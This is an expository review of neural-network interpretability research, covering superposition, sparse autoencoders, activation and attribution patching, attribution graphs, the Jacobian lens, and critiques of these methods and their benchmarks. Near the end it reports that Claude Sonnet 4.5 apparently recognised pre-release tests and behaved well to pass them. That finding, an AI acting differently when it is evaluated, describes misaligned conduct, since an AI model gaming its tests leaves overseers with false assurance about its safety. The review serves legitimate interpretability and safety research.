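Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that networks use superposition to store more features than they have neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. One network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. Some features were more important than others, so errors on them counted more in training.

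When most features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important features, each in its own dimension, and did not store the other three. When features were rarer, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

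Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction, subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU. The table shows the results for features of strength 1 and a constant of 0.31.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 present | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
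| After subtracting and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 present | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After subtracting and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network identifies it correctly but underestimates its value. When features 1 and 3 are both present, it misses both and detects feature 2 instead, which is absent. But if each feature occurs independently in one input out of 100, a given pair occurs together in only one out of 10,000. The network then gains more from storing extra features than it loses through such mistakes.

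Neither of the two stored numbers has a clear meaning on its own, because each changes with several features. The features still exist as directions, so a method that found them would make the network readable again.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* from the language model into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In the simplest version,

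$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

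The pentagon shows why the second term matters. Suppose feature 1 is present with a strength of 2. An autoencoder that has found all five directions can rebuild the stored point exactly, either by giving feature 1 an activation of 2 or by giving features 2 and 5, on either side of it, an activation of 3.24 each. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description, which is correct, and 0.65 for the second, so training favours the correct one. The penalty favours correct descriptions only if the network's features are sparse.

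Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding, including work from the 1990s. In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model.

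Many of the resulting features responded to the same concept in different languages. Some responded to it in images too, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports that researchers could use features to steer the model's behaviour, which is better evidence of a feature's role than a list of texts that activate it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disputed whether such features reflect what a model has learned.

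### Copying an activation from one run to another

Even a well-labelled feature may not affect a particular answer. Researchers test whether part of a model affects an answer by using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard technique but say there is little agreement on how to apply it.

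In Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to", so the right answer becomes "John". The output measure is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

Researchers run the model on both prompts, then run it again on the corrupted prompt with one activation copied from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Mary", that activation carries information about who should get the bag. Nanda copied the residual stream one layer and position at a time and found this information in the early layers at the third name, where the two prompts differ, and in the later layers at the last word. Most of the transfer between the two positions happened in layers 7 and 8.

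The two prompts have the same grammar and mention the same people, so patching doesn't detect anything the model does identically for both. That makes the result easier to interpret, but patching can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model needs two activations to produce an answer, as the complaint classifier needed both "refund" and "late". Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run changes nothing, but copying one corrupted activation into the clean run destroys the answer. If either activation is enough, copying one clean activation restores the answer, and copying one corrupted activation changes nothing. SHAP gave the same credits in both cases, but patching in both directions distinguishes them.

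### The gradient shortcut

Every patch requires another run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each at 100 positions takes 120,000 runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It runs the model once on each prompt, computes the gradient of the output measure *m* with respect to every activation *a* in the corrupted run, and multiplies:

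$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.8. Copying the clean activation into the corrupted run is then estimated to increase the lead of "Mary" over "John" by (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2. Nanda estimates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than real patching for the heads of GPT-2 XL.

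The formula is gradient-times-input applied to a hidden layer. Kramár and colleagues copy corrupted activations into the clean run and take the gradient in that run. If the corrupted activation is zero, their estimate is the clean activation times its gradient, with the sign reversed. But a corrupted prompt is usually a better baseline than zero or a black image, because it is ordinary text and researchers choose which detail it changes.

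The shortcut also has the same weakness under saturation as earlier gradient methods. An attention head weights each earlier token by passing scores through a softmax. If only one of these scores changes, the softmax acts like the sigmoid from the 2010 example. Suppose the score is 6 on the clean prompt, which gives an attention weight of 0.998, and −2 on the corrupted one, which gives 0.119. Real patching lowers the weight by 0.88. The gradient at 6 is only 0.0025, so the shortcut predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02 and makes an important component look irrelevant.

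The estimate can also be too large. If the score rises from 0 to 6, the gradient at the start is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, but the weight levels off after rising by only 0.50. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) examined one badly overestimated connection and found a curve that flattened in this way. Overall, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects and only weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27). They were still more useful for finding circuits than an earlier automated method, probably because a search needs only a rough ranking.

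The approximation's accuracy also depends on the size of the change. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the approximation worked well for single attention heads and most layer outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream.

Kramár and colleagues identify another way to miss important components. An activation's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −4.95 and the estimated total 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

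They correct for saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the estimates. They recommend using the method to choose which components to test with real patching. Those tests reveal any component whose effect was overestimated, but they miss components that were wrongly ranked too low to be tested. To check for these, they patch random groups of the low-ranked components.

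Other remedies came from the saliency literature. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version with integrated gradients, which gives a more accurate approximation than a single gradient. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that this version also finds more faithful circuits. *RelP* (2025) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sixt and colleagues had criticised for often ignoring a network's later layers. In this setting, researchers can compare RelP's estimates directly with the results of real patching.

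### From Dallas to Austin

Patching identifies parts that matter, but not what they represent or how they connect. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers combined sparse features with gradients to map these connections in attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

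Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow this kind of sentence about Dallas.

#### Building the graph

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it reads, but these features come from a transcoder, which reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output. It can therefore take over the layer's work. In the version they used, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

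$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ are the feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. Training penalises both errors and feature activations, as with a sparse autoencoder.

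In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best version of the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features don't reproduce. They also copy the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream from the original model and hold them fixed. The output then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

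The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. This is gradient-times-input again, but here it is exact, because everything between two features is linear once the attention patterns are fixed. Suppose a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 has a weight of 0.6, and an error node adds 0.7. The edges are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.7, and the target's total input is 4.5. The error node's share is the part of that input that nobody can explain.

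A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the weakest nodes and edges and group similar features by hand. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

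Even a perfectly accurate saliency map of the prompt could not show this, because it could highlight only words in the prompt, such as "Dallas", "state" and "capital", and "Texas" isn't one of them.

#### Changing Texas to California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

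They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so it is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step.

The evidence for individual edges is weaker. The researchers changed many features at once, typically chose the layers where the change had the largest effect, and kept the attention patterns fixed. Their way of intervening also guarantees some of the predicted effects on early features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important test. In a broader check, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects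 of removing the first feature. The predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

#### When the graphs explain nothing

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes. They say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

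Fixed attention patterns cause many of the failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The work on induction heads had already explained that step, so the newer method explains less here than the older one. Similarly, when the model correctly picks 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't explain how it selected the right one.

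Error nodes can also make a behavior impossible to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features. A model may give a false answer because something switched off a "can't answer" feature, but the graph wouldn't normally show that feature.

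These gaps matter for Olah's hope of auditing models for hidden dangers. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only modest evidence of safety, since the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph requires a replacement model that takes a lot of compute to build. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, introduced a method that needs only gradients of the original model. The method translates a hidden activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

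It improves on the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. This works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent the same information in different directions. The Jacobian lens first corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

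$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position. The average covers all such positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the unembedding matrix as usual.

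Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "web". A middle layer contains (0, 3), so the logit lens reads "web". If the average Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

the Jacobian lens reads "spider", because later layers usually move the second number into the first.

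SmoothGrad averaged gradients over noisy copies of one photograph, whereas the lens averages them over unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues do this to separate an activation's general effect on the model's output from its use in one sentence. If an activation makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the two effects can cancel, a drawback that Baehrens and colleagues illustrated with irises. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as a local linear approximation of the rest of the model, so the lens also shares the general limits of gradients.

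#### From eight legs to six

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream and left the rest unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

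They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer, and that the swap did not work only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

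The lens can also show a word that the model does not use for its task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name a famous author in that language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens alone would not have revealed this difference.

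Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect and incomplete. It mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. The directions it finds typically account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers conclude that the model reasons with a small set of concepts it could put into words, while most of its processing happens elsewhere.

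### What changed after 2013

These methods use much the same calculus as the 2013 saliency map, but they assign credit to different things, and researchers check the results differently.

| Method | Gradient of | With respect to | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, 2013 | a class score | pixels | appearance, location of the object |
| Attribution patching, 2022 | a difference between two words' scores | any hidden activation | real patching |
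| Attribution graph, 2025 | a feature's input | an earlier feature's activation | suppressing or swapping features |
| Jacobian lens, 2026 | the final residual stream | an earlier residual stream | swapping concepts |

Unlike a single pixel, a feature such as "Texas" has a meaning that people can use to predict the effect of changing the feature. The prediction that Claude would output "Sacramento" was easy to test and could have been wrong.

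Earlier tests that covered part of a photograph were also interventions, but they gave the model unfamiliar inputs, which made the results hard to interpret. Patching mostly avoids this problem because it inserts an activation that the model produced while processing an ordinary sentence. The advantage is smaller when researchers set features to negative multiples of their usual values, which the model would never produce by itself.

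### Testing SHAP on sparse features

Better units do not make an attribution method reliable, as a small study from October 2026 illustrates. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained small classifiers, or probes, to tell from sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small whether a film review was positive. They ranked the features using SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. Then they increased each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

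The table shows the rank correlations between attributions and measured effects for 116 features, using a probe with one hidden layer.

| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the two highest values were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The attribution methods agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, as expected given how much of their mathematics they share.

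These attributions were averages over many reviews. Attributions for single reviews predicted the direction of an effect better, but still weakly. This supports the 2010 argument that one ranking for a whole dataset hides differences between cases.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the attributions identified the affected features fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.792 (guessing gives 0.5). When they deleted the only emotional word, the area fell to 0.520. Deletions may be harder because these methods multiply a feature's activation by the gradient, which gives little or nothing when the activation has dropped to zero.

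The study's correlations are weaker evidence against attribution than they appear. SHAP and the other methods explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2's word predictions. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 does not use it, so an attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test. A fairer comparison would compute attributions for the difference between GPT-2's scores for "wonderful" and "awful", as attribution patching does.

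## The same test applied to sparse autoencoders, 2025 and 2026

In the 2018 tests, a saliency method failed if its maps stayed the same after random numbers replaced the network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting features often scored about as well as features from trained models.

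### Features from random networks

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

- a model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input
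- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that a word looked different every time it occurred

To score a feature, the team had a large language model read texts that activated it and write a description. The model then received texts with some tokens highlighted and judged from the description whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder this way.

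For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's stayed close to chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the autoencoder rebuilt their activations. The trained and random versions differed more in small models. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, such scores had separated trained from random models well.

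A random network can have interpretable features because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Suppose "cat" enters a layer as (1, 0) and "bank" as (0, 1), and random weights turn these into (2, −1) and (1, 3). The two words still have different directions, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates only on "bank". The description "the word *bank*" is then correct and predicts the feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but they left open which effect matters more.

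They expected the features of trained models to be more abstract, and tested this using entropy, which measures how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that activates only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that activates equally on "river", "lake", "pond" and "stream" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy can't replace the other scores, though, because the control, whose features meant nothing, also had high entropy.

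The paper's first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title is closer to the researchers' conclusion that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find no more in trained models than in random ones.

### Is the method or the score at fault?

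In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves and found that the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Heap and colleagues instead compared average scores, which can match even when the explanations are quite different. For example, "the word *bank*" from a random model and "financial fraud" from a trained one could both score 0.9. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the autoencoder.

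The blogger agarriga makes a similar point in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* and expects the scores to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. More specific descriptions may not be enough, because "the word *bank*" is already specific and correct. The score measures whether somebody can predict a feature from its description, so features that are simple for reasons unrelated to training will always do well on it.

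Other measures do separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest the difference comes from the data. A rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so a random language model gets some meaningful features from its input, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

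Three of the same four researchers based another such measure on gradients. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. They computed the gradient of every active output feature with respect to every active input feature. With 32 active features on each side, there are 1,024 gradients per token. If most are close to zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features, which makes the computation easier to follow.

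Many more of these gradients were close to zero in trained Pythia models than in random ones. This held for ordinary autoencoders, and the difference was larger when training also penalised large gradients. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, but here they also predicted the effects of larger ones. When the researchers lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median was 2.5), the gradient predicted the size of the effect almost exactly in 97.7% of cases. The method so far covers one MLP layer at a time, so it can't trace a whole circuit.

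### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They tested four autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active at a time.

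When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so the features could be found.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data while missing most features. This is worrying for anyone trying to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

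Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. A *frozen decoder* keeps the random feature directions it starts with. A *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The table shows the paper's central comparison.

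| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are less damning than they look, because the soft-frozen decoder, which accounts for the best of the restricted results, is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move a long way towards a real one, and its encoder can learn freely.

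The completely frozen versions did clearly worse on two of the measures. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. The editing score fell from about 0.73 to roughly 0.6 with either one frozen.

The results on predicting concepts are the most troubling. In one setting, the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained version, but its encoder had been trained, and this test uses the encoder's activations. With a frozen encoder the score was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

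Their finding that good scores don't guarantee meaningful features seems right, but they use the word "match" for all the restricted versions, and it is too strong for the completely frozen ones. They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against autoencoders.

### Noisy benchmarks

Some of these differences may also be too small to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each test in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. On the test of predicting a concept from one feature, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.03 in the table is smaller, so a single run of each autoencoder couldn't show which was better.

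Two other SAEBench scores failed more seriously. They measure what happens to a classifier after researchers delete the features most relevant to a concept. When researchers deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, so an untrained autoencoder scored higher than a trained one.

Chanin also compared four very similar autoencoders, training each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other measures evaluates concept prediction on 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. This suggests part of the problem is ordinary noise, which more data can reduce.

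### Google DeepMind tries a simpler method

A feature can reflect something the model learned and still have little practical use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with recognising when a user intends harm, a task that matters outside interpretability research.

The team trained classifiers on the activations of a Gemma chat model, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They tested the classifiers on prompts from other sources with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it had less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

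The opposite happened. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, had an area under the curve of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

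The comparison slightly understates the value of autoencoders, because inspecting their features led the researchers to correct the data, which also helped the linear probe. One of the most useful features responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders could reveal such accidental patterns about as well.

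Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research lower priority because of this and similar findings elsewhere. They still expected autoencoders to help with exploring unexplained behaviour. They weren't sure how to interpret their result, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do worse in the comparison.

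A linear probe also needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Olah hoped to find problems that nobody had thought of, and a test on harmful prompts gives little evidence of whether a method can do that.

### Complete or useful understanding?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large network is probably too complex for any explanation of its inner workings to be both accurate and short enough for people to grasp. They pointed to a series of methods, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, that had attracted great interest and then disappointed. They proposed starting with high-level concepts and looking for the patterns of activity that represent them, rather than building up from neurons and circuits.

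The complexity argument is a serious objection to the hope of proving that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing, but it is much weaker against partial explanations. For example, Lindsey and colleagues didn't need to explain the rest of the model to show that Claude used "Texas" to get from Dallas to Austin.

Neel Nanda, one of the field's leading figures, has moved some way towards the critics. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tasks with a clear result. The team wrote that in 2024 it had relied too much on measuring how accurately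 autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing what a better score meant for actual uses.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

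This is good evidence that partial understanding can already be useful, because the ordinary tests alone had been falsely reassuring. The correction was incomplete, though, so 8% may not be the true rate. The result also supports simple methods more than elaborate ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques. Finding one direction for a high-level concept is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so both sides could claim this success.

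Others worry that the pragmatic approach would discourage valuable research. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done worse if they had pursued only work likely to prove useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, researchers will end up pursuing whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

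DeepMind's experience with autoencoders reasonably answers the first worry, since the team learned less than it hoped from a year of curiosity-driven work without a clear test. The second worry is harder to answer. Research on curve detectors would probably have failed any proxy task in 2020, yet it produced some of the best evidence that networks contain understandable parts. The DeepMind team does leave room for exploratory projects and says ambitious research should continue.

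### Proposed standards of evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely comparing interpretability results with those from random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 film reviews could predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

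The proposed test compares the trained network's score with the scores of, say, 20 random versions of it. If there were no real difference between them, the trained network would have the highest of the 21 scores 1 time in 21, or about 4.8% of the time. Many methods require no retraining, so the test takes little compute even for large models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can all pass. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two pathways is active, and normally both are. One researcher could present the first pathway as the circuit and another could present the second, and either pathway would reproduce the network's answers. Switching off just one of them would not change those answers. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, and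 designing interventions that can distinguish them.

Interventions can fail a test of this kind too. In one common approach, researchers propose an algorithm and search for the part of the activations that corresponds to each of its variables. They then swap that part between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a match always exists if the rule for matching variables to activations can be complicated enough. It also reports experiments that found such matches even in networks that couldn't do the task. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence when the matching rule is simple, as it was when Lindsey and colleagues exchanged Texas for California.

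Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five criteria:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** do estimated effects agree with the effects of real interventions?
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour does the explanation cover?
- **Stability:** does the result survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt?
- **Causal validity:** does the behaviour depend on the identified parts, and are those parts enough to produce it?
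- **Human interpretability:** do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it?

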